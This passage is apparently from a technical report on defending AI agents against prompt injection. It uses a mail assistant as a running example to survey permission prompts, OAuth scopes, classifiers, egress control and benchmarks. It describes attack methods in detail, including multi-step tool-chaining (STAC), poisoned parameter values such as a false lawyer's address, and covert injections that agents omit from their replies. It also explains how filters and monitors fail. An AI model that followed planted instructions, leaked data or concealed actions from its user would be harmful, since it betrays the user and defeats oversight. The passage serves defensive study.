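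Such a check adds more protection when more attacks succeed without it. Trajectory Labs, a testing company working for Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each on the model versions current in July 2026. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with automatic review. Attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09 per cent of the time with no added safeguards and never in auto mode. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, so an attacker who optimised them against the current ones might succeed more often.

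These studies all concern code, so their figures may not apply to the mail assistant. A prompt such as "Send contract-2026.pdf to j.doe@outsider.example?" is easier to judge than most shell commands, and the employee will see fewer prompts if the assistant asks only about outside recipients. Approval doesn't help when the employee is the attacker, because they would approve their own fraudulent message, so the company would need someone else to approve it.

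When an agent runs unattended, nobody is there to approve its tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code running unattended with no other mode set deny any call that needs approval, unless the operator has allowed it through a rule or a hook (a small program that checks calls). This is safe but can leave the work unfinished, so operators have a reason to write broad rules in advance.

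### Tokens and scopes

If the employee approves, or nobody asks, the harness attaches a credential and sends the request. Most large services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program to act for them without giving it their password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) adopts it for servers reached over the web, though authorization is optional in MCP. Servers running on the user's own machine take their credentials from the local environment instead. For the mail assistant, the process would run like this:

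1. The assistant's client contacts the mail server without a token. The server refuses the request and indicates where to get a token and which scopes it needs.
2. The client opens a browser page at the authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
3. The employee signs in and agrees to the scopes.
4. The authorization server returns a code, which the client exchanges for an access token.
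5. The client attaches the token to every later request.

The employee consents at step 3, perhaps months before the stranger's email arrives. Every later message relies on that consent, whatever led the model to send it.

On each request, the mail service must check that the token is valid, has not expired and was issued for this service. It then checks the scopes. If the employee had agreed only to let the assistant read mail, the service would return something like this (the scope's name is invented):

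```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope", scope="mail:send"
```

The contract would stay where it was. A narrow scope is the most dependable protection so far, because the service enforces it outside the agent.

After a refusal, the Model Context Protocol recommends that a client acting for a user request a new token with the earlier scopes plus the missing one. The employee then sees another consent page, and the studies of approval give little reason to expect them to read it carefully. If they agree, the new token also covers sending, so one legitimate request to send a message can leave the permission in place for a later attack.

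Most employees would want a mail assistant to send mail, so its token probably already includes the scope for sending. If so, the service accepts the contract, because the token is genuine, the client is the one the employee authorised, and nothing in the request identifies the stranger. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the service. In an injection the attacker doesn't have to steal the token, since the assistant uses it on the attacker's behalf.

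A service can define more specific scopes. MCP lets a server choose which scopes to require based on a request's arguments, so the mail service could require an extra scope for emails to outside recipients. That would protect employees who never write to outsiders. For everyone else, the service still couldn't tell a contract the employee meant to send to a lawyer from one a stranger requested.

MCP also requires each token to work at only one server, and forbids servers from passing on the tokens they receive. A malicious server connected to the assistant therefore shouldn't be able to use the token it receives to read the employee's mail. This protects the services from one another, but the assistant holds a valid token for each. It can read the contract with the drive's token and send it with the mail service's token, even if both services check their tokens correctly.

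### The confused deputy

The problem is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into code a computer can run, collected statistics in a file in a system directory. So the operators gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory, including the company's billing records.

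Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing information was lost.

Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the user's permissions to write the user's output and its own to write statistics, but it couldn't tell the operating system which it meant to use. The compiler couldn't reject all file names in the system directory, because some users had legitimate reasons to write there, and a list of forbidden files would have needed updating whenever someone added a sensitive one. The company then added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

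The mail assistant is in the same position as the compiler, but its calls are harder to label. The compiler's programmers knew which lines of code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they could have labelled each one. The assistant's model writes every call from a single context window that mixes the employee's text with the stranger's, and no line of code marks where it stops acting for the employee and starts acting for the stranger.

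Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The user would have passed the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no capability for it. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved that capabilities and ordinary access control are fundamentally different. They also gave the first formal definition, in a programming-language setting, of a system free of confused deputy attacks.

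The Model Context Protocol documentation uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem, in which an attacker exploits an MCP server that relays requests to another company's service and obtains a token without the user's consent. It recommends asking the user for consent separately for each client. This doesn't help with the stranger's email, because the employee did consent to the mail assistant. A product can therefore follow the advice and still be a confused deputy in Hardy's sense.

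The choice of credential also determines who can exploit the assistant. An assistant that uses the employee's own token can do no more than the employee can. Some companies instead give an agent its own account, with access to records that individual employees can't open. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, warns that the agent may then give users access to tools they could not otherwise use. A dishonest employee then has as much to gain from misleading the assistant as an outsider does.

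Under Hardy's idea, the mail assistant would get a separate, narrow permission for each task. A request for a summary would let it only read the week's mail, and a request to send the contract to the lawyer would let it send only that file to that recipient. The harness would have to work out these limits from the employee's words before the assistant read anything from outside. The same difficulty restricts AgentDojo's tool filter, and policy languages and data-flow tracking are attempts to overcome it.

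## Filters on what the agent reads and sends

If the employee's token covers sending and nobody reads the approval prompt, every permission check will let the assistant send the contract. Filters instead check what the assistant reads and writes, and where it sends things. Some trim search results before the model reads them. Others screen or label incoming text, and the rest redact or block what goes out.

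### Trimming search results

An assistant that searches the shared drive may find files that the employee has no right to open. Retrieval trimming removes them before the model reads the results. The search service compares each record's access list with the identity of the person the agent is working for. If *M* is the set of records that match the search and *A*(*u*) is the set that user *u* may read, the agent receives

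*M* ∩ *A*(*u*)

Trimming follows a fixed rule about identities, so nothing written in a document can change the outcome. It matters most when the agent searches through its own account, because without trimming the agent might give a junior employee the salary file. When trimming fails, it is usually because the access lists are wrong. Someone has shared a folder with the whole company by mistake, or the search index still holds an old list after the owner has restricted the file. An agent makes these mistakes more harmful because it can quickly find files that nobody would have found by browsing.

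Trimming does nothing against an outsider who steers the employee's own assistant, because the rule depends on who the user is, and the user is still the employee. The outsider's email belongs to *A*(*u*) because the outsider sent it to the employee, and the contract belongs to *A*(*u*) because the employee works with it. The service correctly returns both, which puts the email's instruction and the contract it targets in the same context window.

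Trimming limits the loss to files the employee can open, but a finance director can open a great many. The company could trim further, for example by hiding outside mail while the assistant works on contracts. But an employee who asks for a summary of the week's email wants outside messages included.

### Classifiers that look for planted instructions

An injection classifier scores a piece of text, usually one tool result, on how likely it is to contain instructions aimed at the agent. Most are small language models trained on labelled examples. If the score exceeds a threshold, the harness drops the result, or stops the task and asks a person. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Liu (2026) writes in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that classifiers are the easiest defence to deploy because they require no change to the agent or its model.

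Filters fail by misclassifying text. A classifier can usually use only the wording and layout, but whether an instruction is malicious depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted. For example, "Please pay by Friday" is an ordinary line in an invoice, and an article about prompt injection may quote a real attack in full.

Scans of the web show how common false positives are. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They found 27,860 matches but confirmed only 12,075 as instructions meant for a machine. Tutorials, documentation and news articles can contain the same phrases. In a scan by Google, many of the false positives came from research papers and security articles.

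### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company's assistants read 10,000 tool results a day, of which 10 are malicious. The classifier catches 95 per cent of malicious results and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless ones. On an average day it would do this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

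Of about 109 flagged results, 9 or 10 are real attacks. One attack gets through about every two days. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = *pd* ÷ (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

where *p* is the share of results that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate. Here it is 8.7 per cent. Harmless results outnumber malicious ones by 999 to 1, so even a small *f* produces far more alarms than the attacks do. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem.

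Real detectors do no better at that ratio. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained two detectors that had F1 scores above 0.98 on a test set with many attacks. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged inputs that are attacks, with the share of attacks caught. From the detectors' error rates, Shire and Kim calculated that precision would be 7.0 and 3.8 per cent with 999 harmless inputs for every injection.

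If the harness blocks everything it flags, about 100 harmless results a day never reach the assistant. The harm to users depends on how many results each task needs. If false alarms were independent, a task that reads 50 results would have about a 40 per cent chance of having at least one blocked. Blocking also doesn't stop the attacks that the filter misses, and an outsider can keep sending email. If each message had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, an outsider who sent 14 would have a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

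Sending the flagged results to a reviewer avoids most of the broken tasks, but the work is dull. At three minutes each, 109 alarms take about five and a half hours a day, and 11 out of 12 are false. A reviewer may well tire of them, as users of coding agents tire of permission prompts. An alarm is more useful as one input to a later decision. The assistant could read the flagged email and carry on, while the harness holds any outgoing message in that task for approval. A person would then review only the tasks that both raise an alarm and try to send something out.

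The example may also assume too many attacks. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages, or about one page in 124,000. At that rate, a classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean pages would raise more than 1,200 false alarms for each infected page. The true share of infected pages is probably higher, because a phrase search misses unusual wording. Attacks will also be more common at a company with valuable contracts than on random web pages, so the company would have to estimate *p* from its own traffic.

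### Measured false alarms and misses

A detector with acceptable overall scores can still block too many legitimate prompts, according to *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026). In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) therefore compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of only 0.1 per cent. On their test set of chat requests and application data, their own detector caught 65.3 per cent of injections and the widely used PromptGuard caught 9.4 per cent. Among the company's 10,000 daily results, 10 of which are attacks, the PromptShield detector would raise about 10 false alarms, catch six or seven attacks and miss three or four. About two in five of its alarms would be real.

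Those tests did not involve tool calls. Liu tested 15 downloadable detectors on the text that agents read, using AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at a shop and an airline. Liu first replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a model, which gave 339 AgentDojo results and 1,533 τ-bench results that were certain to be harmless. Liu then planted published attacks in the data, replayed the calls, and counted a result as injected if it had changed. The comparison also included BIPIA, an older collection of injections in emails, tables and code.

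In the table, the first two columns of figures use each detector's default threshold. The last three give the share of injections caught when the threshold is set to allow 1 per cent false alarms on that test set.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks stopped | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 (2024) | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
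| PIGuard (2025) | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger version (2025) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor (2026) | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Wolf Defender (2026) | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs (2026) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A company that chose its detector by BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, but at the same false-alarm rate PIGuard misses nearly every AgentDojo injection. At its default threshold, it would stop well over half of the harmless tasks. It gave the highest possible injection score to a tool's confirmation that it had updated a password. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues similarly found that a ProtectAI classifier sharply cut attacks on AgentDojo but produced so many false positives that the agent became much less useful.

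Liu attributes these differences to the form of the training data. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. They also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. Training on the attack text didn't help PIGuard, which caught 52.1 per cent of the τ-bench injections that used those 53 instructions and 55.8 per cent of those that used the others. Horizon-Labs' training data contained none of the test attacks that Liu searched for, but it included many documents and tool results with planted instructions.

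Except for PIGuard, no method, including the otherwise good detectors, caught more than 39 per cent of injections that asked for a harmless task unrelated to the user's. Most caught 20 per cent or less. The attacks were also static, so all the catch rates are upper limits for an adaptive attacker.

Horizon-Labs' zero false alarms out of 339 also need some caution, because the true rate could be up to about 0.9 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, the company could still get nearly 90 false alarms a day. On τ-bench, Horizon-Labs flagged 0.7 per cent. A company can easily get a better estimate by running a detector on a few weeks of its own tool results before letting it block anything.

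Security teams are likely to get more false alarms than other users. Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless but deliberately difficult prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects from public collections. Their best detector flagged 31 per cent of them. Adding 419 harmless examples with security language to its training data cut the false alarm rate on prompts the researchers had written themselves from 48 to 0.1 per cent, but left the rate on the public prompts at 31 per cent. A higher threshold would not help much, because most of the wrongly flagged prompts scored above 0.9. Because the prompts were chosen to be difficult, the 31 per cent rate does not predict the rate for ordinary mail.

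Tool descriptions also need screening, because the model reads them. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a detection method on 503 tools, 377 of them with injected instructions. With the model Qwen3-14B, the method missed 3.5 per cent of the injected tools and wrongly flagged 12.7 per cent of the harmless ones. With Mistral-7B, it missed 56.2 per cent of the injected tools. A false-alarm rate of 12.7 per cent would be far too high for email, but a company adds new tools rarely enough that a person can check each alarm.

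### Marking untrusted text

The harness can label all outside text, rather than remove suspicious text, and leave the model to treat it with care. Debenedetti and colleagues tried putting special delimiters around every tool result and telling the model in the prompt to ignore instructions between them. Because the harness checks only where the text came from, not its content, there are no false alarms in the usual sense, but the model may become less likely to follow instructions that the user wanted followed.

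Marking untrusted text works only to the extent that the model follows the markers. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models as operators of a computer network, with malicious instructions hidden in tickets, logs and chat messages. Across 240 attacks, the models chose an unsafe action 82.5 per cent of the time with no defence and 18.3 per cent with Spotlighting, a method of marking untrusted text. A plain safety instruction in the prompt cut the rate to about 26 per cent, so most of the reduction didn't require markers. A permission check that compared each risky change with trusted approval records let none of the 240 attacks through, though the test assumed the attacker couldn't alter those records.

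The label for a message's source can also be wrong. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent with access to real email, chat and wallet accounts set up for the test. All 15 attacks through group chats succeeded with each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, whereas attacks by email succeeded 2 to 20 per cent of the time. The harness passed other group members' messages to the model under the user's role but labelled emails as tool results. The group-chat attacks were also worded more directly than the emails, so the label may not explain the whole difference. A model trained to rank the user above tool results can't apply that ranking correctly if the harness mislabels the source.

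About 70 per cent of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in web pages were in parts that browsers don't display, such as comments and metadata. In their 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models followed up to 8 per cent of the injections when the page arrived as plain text, but only 0.2 to 1.1 per cent when the format preserved the page's structure. A harness that converts a page to plain text before the model reads it removes the structure that marks these parts. A filter that drops the undisplayed parts would remove most of these injections without having to judge their meaning, but an attacker can also put instructions in the visible text.

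### Redacting sensitive data and links

After the model writes a message, a redaction filter checks the text and attachments for material that shouldn't be sent. It may look for documents labeled "confidential", passages that a classifier flags as sensitive, or strings with a known format, such as card numbers. It then masks the material or blocks the message. In the mail assistant's case, a "confidential" label on the contract would be enough for the filter to keep it from the stranger, even though the model had followed the planted instruction.

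Redaction fails when sensitive information doesn't have the expected form. A contract without a label looks like any other document, and a summary of its terms may reveal as much as the contract itself without matching any pattern. A filter that does recognize the contract would also stop an employee from sending it to the company's lawyer, unless its rule also checks the recipient and someone keeps the list of approved recipients up to date.

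Links need their own filter because a reply can leak data without any call to `send_mail`. If the program that displays the reply loads images automatically, it sends a request to whatever image address the model wrote, and whoever runs the server receives any data in that address. A link filter removes addresses that aren't on an approved list. It fails if it misses a link that the display program recognises. Microsoft's link filter failed in this way in EchoLeak, an attack on its Copilot assistant that researchers disclosed in 2025.

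A second model can instead judge the whole outgoing call against the user's request. In Shayoni and colleagues' test, such a judge, which never read the untrusted text, reduced unsafe actions to 10 per cent. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026), a judge was less useful with a stronger agent, GPT-5.6 Terra, which resisted 42 of 43 attacks with no defence. Adding the judge did not improve security, though with only one successful attack to prevent, the test could hardly have shown a benefit. With the judge, the failure rate on harmless tasks rose to 11.5 per cent (6 of 52).

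Shaw also found errors in how an existing benchmark measured such filters. The benchmark reported a high rate of wrongly rejected tasks for an agent with no defence, which is impossible, because it counted ordinary faults, such as a missing file, as rejections. Only 4 of its 43 attacks reached the agent, so a filter tested on it could have been credited with stopping attacks that never arrived.

Zhao and colleagues combined an input filter with rules on tool calls. The rules took the filter's alarms into account, but an alarm alone did not block a call. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the combination stopped all the attacks in their collection. On 123 ordinary tasks, it held 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. The researchers had written the rules with these attacks in mind, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the combination would stop other attacks. The low rate of interruptions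 is more informative, although many of the tools in the ordinary tasks had no specific rule, and a company with more sensitive systems would see more interruptions.

### Egress control

An egress control checks only the destination of a request and allows or refuses it according to a list. It doesn't need to recognise the contract or detect the injection, so disguising either makes no difference. If the assistant can send mail only to the company's own domain and the lawyer's address, the contract can't go to the stranger's address, whatever the model has read.

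A limit on where the assistant can send data has to sit where the real destination is visible. A firewall that inspects network connections can't limit who receives email, because every message goes through the company's own mail server, which is allowed. That limit belongs in the harness or the mail service. Tools that seem only to read need limits too. When `fetch_page` requests a web page, the site's owner learns the full address requested, which may contain data. The display program needs a similar limit on the images it loads, as a backup if the link filter fails.

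A strict list of approved addresses makes the assistant less useful. An assistant for research has to open pages that nobody approved in advance, and a salesperson writes to new customers every day. Companies tend to respond by approving whole services, including some that anyone can use. If the list includes a public file-sharing site, the attacker can open an account there and collect the contract from an approved address.

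Egress control also doesn't prevent harm that stays inside the company. In the email, the stranger could tell the assistant to delete files, mislead the employee about an invoice, or send a false message to a colleague, and none of these requires sending anything to a forbidden destination.

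## Attacks that use only permitted tools

The mail assistant is allowed to open the employee's files and to send mail. If a stranger's email gets it to open the contract and send the stranger a summary of the terms, each call can pass every check that looks at one call at a time, because only the combination does harm.

### Why single-call checks miss a chain

Opening the contract and writing to outsiders can combine in four ways, and three are harmless:

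| | Sends no mail outside | Sends mail outside |
|---|---|---|
| Has not opened the contract | Harmless | Harmless |
| Has opened the contract | Harmless | May leak the contract |

A check that examines calls one at a time has to treat a `send_mail` call the same way in both rows, because it has no record of what the assistant opened earlier. It can block all outside mail, block all reading of contracts, or accept the leak. Sometimes the check can detect the leak from the call alone, for instance when the attachment is named `contract-2026.pdf`, but a summary of the terms has no such label.

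A check that remembers earlier calls can do better. For example, it could hold back any message to an outside address once the assistant has opened a confidential file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, calls such checks history-based and points out that they work only when the monitor observes the relevant calls. If one agent reads the contract on Monday and another mails the first agent's notes on Tuesday, a monitor that keeps only a single session's history misses the connection.

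Tools for such chains are easy to find. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, searched 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers for ones that an attacker could chain together, with one tool bringing in outside text, another reading private data and a third sending data out. They found 1,062 such tools (8.7 per cent), on 370 servers. The tools are legitimate, and the attacker needs only a place to plant text and an address at which to receive the data.

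Ordinary work also involves reading private data and then writing somewhere else, which makes it hard to write a rule against this pattern. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave five models 147 tasks in workspaces that contained fake credentials, with no attacker involved. Some tasks asked only for a summary, report or script, so the agent could have left the credentials out. The agents still carried them across a boundary in 11.5 to 41.3 per cent of those runs, depending on the model. A monitor that flags every private read followed by a write will therefore interrupt a lot of legitimate work, although some of those alarms would be justified.

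A series of permitted actions can also do harm when their combined effect exceeds a limit. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-30B share calendar details under a limit on the total. Each disclosure was permissible, but in 22 of 60 runs the total exceeded what the user had agreed to. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, the total still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented every failure and blocked none of 120 harmless runs. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

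Even a complete record of one run is sometimes not enough. Pandey and colleagues use the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offers are permissible. But if the reason for the busy slot caused the difference, the offer reveals something about that reason. The rule concerns pairs of runs, *t* and *t*′:

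if request(*t*) = request(*t*′) and free(*t*) = free(*t*′), then offer(*t*) = offer(*t*′)

A single run can't break this rule, because the rule compares runs with each other. So a check that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can never raise an alarm at all, however sophisticated it is. The researchers used nine language models as single-call judges, and eight approved every step of the leaking runs. Eight of the nine caught the leak in all 30 trials when they were shown both runs together.

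This kind of leak is probably a minor worry compared with a stolen contract. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no sign of it in 80 runs, and a developer can prevent it by giving the assistant only the free slots, without the reasons, when it writes the offer.

### STAC: chains built on purpose

A malicious employee can spread a chain of tool calls over a conversation so that no single request looks wrong. *STAC* (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining; Li, He and colleagues, 2025) automates this attack. In one example, the agent compresses an important document, deletes the original as a duplicate, and later clears out old archives, which destroys the last copy.

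The researchers built and ran each case in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 planned a chain of two to six tool calls in which the harm becomes apparent only at the last call.
2. GPT-4.1, in a separate role, ran each call in a simulated environment and revised any that failed, until the whole chain worked.
3. Qwen3-32B wrote harmless-looking user messages that would plausibly lead to every call except the last.
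4. GPT-4.1 then played the user and had up to three messages in which to get the tested agent to make the last call.

The study used 483 cases in 66 simulated environments, including banking, travel and office work. The researchers tested agents built on eight models: two versions of GPT-4.1, two Llama models, three Mistral models and one Qwen model. On average, 80.0 per cent of attacks succeeded after one message and 91.2 per cent after three. The lowest rate after three messages was 77.8 per cent, for Magistral-Small, which sometimes lacked the skill to finish the task. Outright refusals were rare for every model.

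The researchers inserted the earlier calls in each chain as conversation history instead of having the tested agent make them, so the agent took over a job that it seemed to have been doing willingly. The success rates therefore measure how often an agent finishes a chain that is already under way. An agent might have refused earlier if it had made every call itself.

In a comparison on 390 of the cases, the full method succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time, while a single message with the same final goal and no chain before it succeeded 72.8 per cent of the time. The chain helped, but these agents often failed to recognise a harmful final request even without a long history before it.

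Li, He and colleagues then tried to defend GPT-4.1 with instructions in its prompt. The best instruction told the agent to weigh the harms and benefits of each tool call in light of the whole conversation. Another told it to summarise the user's intent. They also tested Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, by applying it to the user's messages.

| Defence on GPT-4.1 | Success after 1 message | After 2 | After 3 |
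|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting | 85.3% | 91.7% | 92.5% |
| Summarise the user's intent | 79.3% | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Weigh harms and benefits | 58.6% | 80.5% | 86.7% |

The harm-benefit prompt cut the success rate by 28.8 percentage points after one message, but by only 6.7 points after three, when it was no better than the summary. An employee who can rephrase a request twice gets past most of this protection. The experiment did not test permission rules or a separate monitor, and all eight models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

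An employee could also start a new conversation for each step. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents a benchmark for this version of the attack, in which testers clear the conversation between harmless-looking subtasks. Telling the model to consider the whole conversation can't help, because it never receives the earlier steps. The company would need a check outside the conversation, such as one that compares an employee's requests over several days.

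### The right tool with the wrong value

When the assistant leaks the contract to a stranger, it makes at least one call that the employee's task didn't need. An outsider can avoid the extra call by changing a value in a necessary one. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the company's lawyer, and an email in the mailbox gives a false new address for the lawyer. The assistant opens the right file and calls `send_mail` once, as it should, but with the wrong recipient.

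An injection classifier has little to detect, because the email contains no commands. A filter that limits the assistant to the tools it needs will leave `send_mail` available. A list of approved recipients would stop the message only if the lawyer's address is already on the list and the assistant can't add new ones.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, call this task tampering and built a benchmark for it at Amazon. They count planted text as an injection if it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. In one case, a buyer disputes a damaged purchase. The authorised refund in the platform's order record is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence lists $1,074.99. The agent is supposed to issue a refund either way, so only the amount reveals the attack.

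The benchmark has 90 cases: 28 in an office, 31 in software project maintenance and 31 in an online marketplace. For each case, the researchers fixed the task and the harmful outcome, then varied what the planted text was meant to make the agent believe. The text might state the attacker's goal outright, or contain a made-up refund policy or a wrong figure for the amount on record. This gave 1,343 attacks with a single target, plus one combined attack per case. The researchers ran the attacks on five models, the newest being Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.

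The table compares two defences. The first is the part of a system called DRIFT that detects and removes suspicious text in tool results. The second is Progent, in which a model writes a policy for the task and software blocks tool calls that break it.

| What the planted text targets | No defence | Detection and removal | Tool policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's goal | 15.0% | 2.4% | 12.4% |
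| The rule for deciding | 21.2% | 5.4% | 18.6% |
| The consequences of an action | 13.7% | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| The actions available | 19.0% | 3.9% | 17.0% |
| The meaning of an observed value | 12.4% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| The current facts | 18.6% | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| All attacks, including combined | 17.0% | 6.6% | 15.4% |

Detection and removal cut attacks on the goal by 84 per cent, but attacks on the facts by only 35 per cent and attacks on the meaning of a value by 23 per cent. On the two models examined in detail, this defence fully removed about four in five of the texts that targeted the goal and roughly three in ten of those that targeted facts or meanings. A false statement about an order total, for example, looks much like a true one. Earlier injection benchmarks mostly test attempts to change the goal, so a defence can score well on them and still have this weakness.

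On the two models examined in detail, the tool policy blocked only 8 of the 116 calls that carried an attacker's value. Rules about arguments blocked all 8. The list of permitted tools stopped none, because the attacks used tools that the tasks required. When there was no attack, the policy reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 95.3 to 74.9 per cent. Repeating the user's request after each tool result did better, lowering the attack success rate to 10.4 per cent with no loss of completed tasks.

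Repeating the user's request may work partly because of how the benchmark is written. Each request names the record or procedure that determines the decision, so repeating it reminds the agent where to look. Real users often leave this out, and agents might then believe false claims more often. On the other hand, the researchers paired every attack with a task that reaches the targeted decision, and a real attacker can't be sure that a user will request one.

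An agent that resists blunt instructions may still accept false criteria. In *ToolHazard* (2026), a basic form of injected instruction succeeded only 1.2 per cent of the time against GPT-5 and 3.5 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks on the criteria used in the agent's reasoning succeeded 45.0 per cent of the time against GPT-5 and 63.2 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same attacks succeeded less often against the older GPT-4.1 (30.4 per cent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (32.7 per cent). Wording also affects the success rate, as a different style of injected instruction succeeded 51.5 per cent of the time against GPT-5.

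### Checking who may set a value

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call the same weakness parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. They extended AgentDojo with 144 pairs of cases, each containing a clean and an attacked version of the same user task. An attack counted as successful if the agent executed a call containing the attacker's value. With no defence, attacks succeeded in 93.06 per cent of cases with Qwen3.6-27B and 57.64 per cent with GPT-4o. Spotlighting reduced the rate to 69.44 per cent on Qwen but did not reduce it on GPT-4o.

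Their own defence, AuthorityFlow, treats the source of each value as something to authorise. For the lawyer's address, it would work like this:

1. Before the assistant proposes a recipient, a separate model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions. It decides which sources may determine the lawyer's address, perhaps the company directory but not the body of an incoming email. The system then freezes that decision.
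2. When the assistant proposes a `send_mail` call, the defence traces the recipient back to the text that it came from.
3. The call runs only if that text really supports the address and comes from an authorised source.

AuthorityFlow cut the attack success rate to 9.03 per cent on Qwen and 5.56 per cent on GPT-4o. Without its test of whether a source has authority, the rate on Qwen rose to 62.50 per cent, so that test provided most of the protection. The share of tasks completed in the clean cases fell moderately, from 90.28 to 82.64 per cent on Qwen and from 81.94 to 73.61 per cent on GPT-4o.

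Blocking a poisoned call doesn't complete the user's task. Under attack, the Qwen agent completed only 27.08 per cent of tasks with AuthorityFlow alone, and 58.33 per cent when a further step repaired the blocked call's value and submitted it for another check. The defence also depends on which model does the checking. With Llama-3.3-70B as the checker, 24.31 per cent of attacks succeeded. An attacker who knew about the checker might succeed more often by writing text to mislead it, but these tests did not include such attacks. CaMeL, a design that tracks data through the agent, stopped nearly all the attacks in both this study and Amazon's, but agents using it completed far fewer ordinary tasks.

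### Attacks that never surface in the reply

An employee might catch a wrong recipient or an extra message if the assistant mentioned it. Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Will the User Ever Know?*, measured how often agents do. They divided successful injections into overt ones, which the final reply reveals, and covert ones, which it does not:

attack success rate = overt success rate + covert success rate

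The paper ran existing attacks on 949 AgentDojo cases and used GPT-4o to judge the replies, with some human checks. The table shows the results for AgentDojo's strongest built-in attack, with no defence in place.

| Model | Attack succeeded | Succeeded covertly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% |

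At least half of the successful attacks on each model were covert, meaning they left no trace in the agent's final reply. A final reply tends to describe the agent's last actions, and after many of the covert attacks the agent had gone back to the user's task, so the omission does not necessarily show an intent to deceive. The covert share also depends on the attack. Another published method succeeded on Llama 32.1 per cent of the time, but covertly only 2.6 per cent of the time.

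*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which most scenarios required an entry to make the agent carry out a harmful action and also produce a reply that didn't reveal it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike most real attackers, participants could read the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, but each attempt allowed only one planted text and no follow-up.

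In one of the competition's scenarios, the user asks the agent to summarize urgent email, and a planted message gets the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack needs no outside recipient, so egress control has nothing to block, and the summary looks ordinary to the user.

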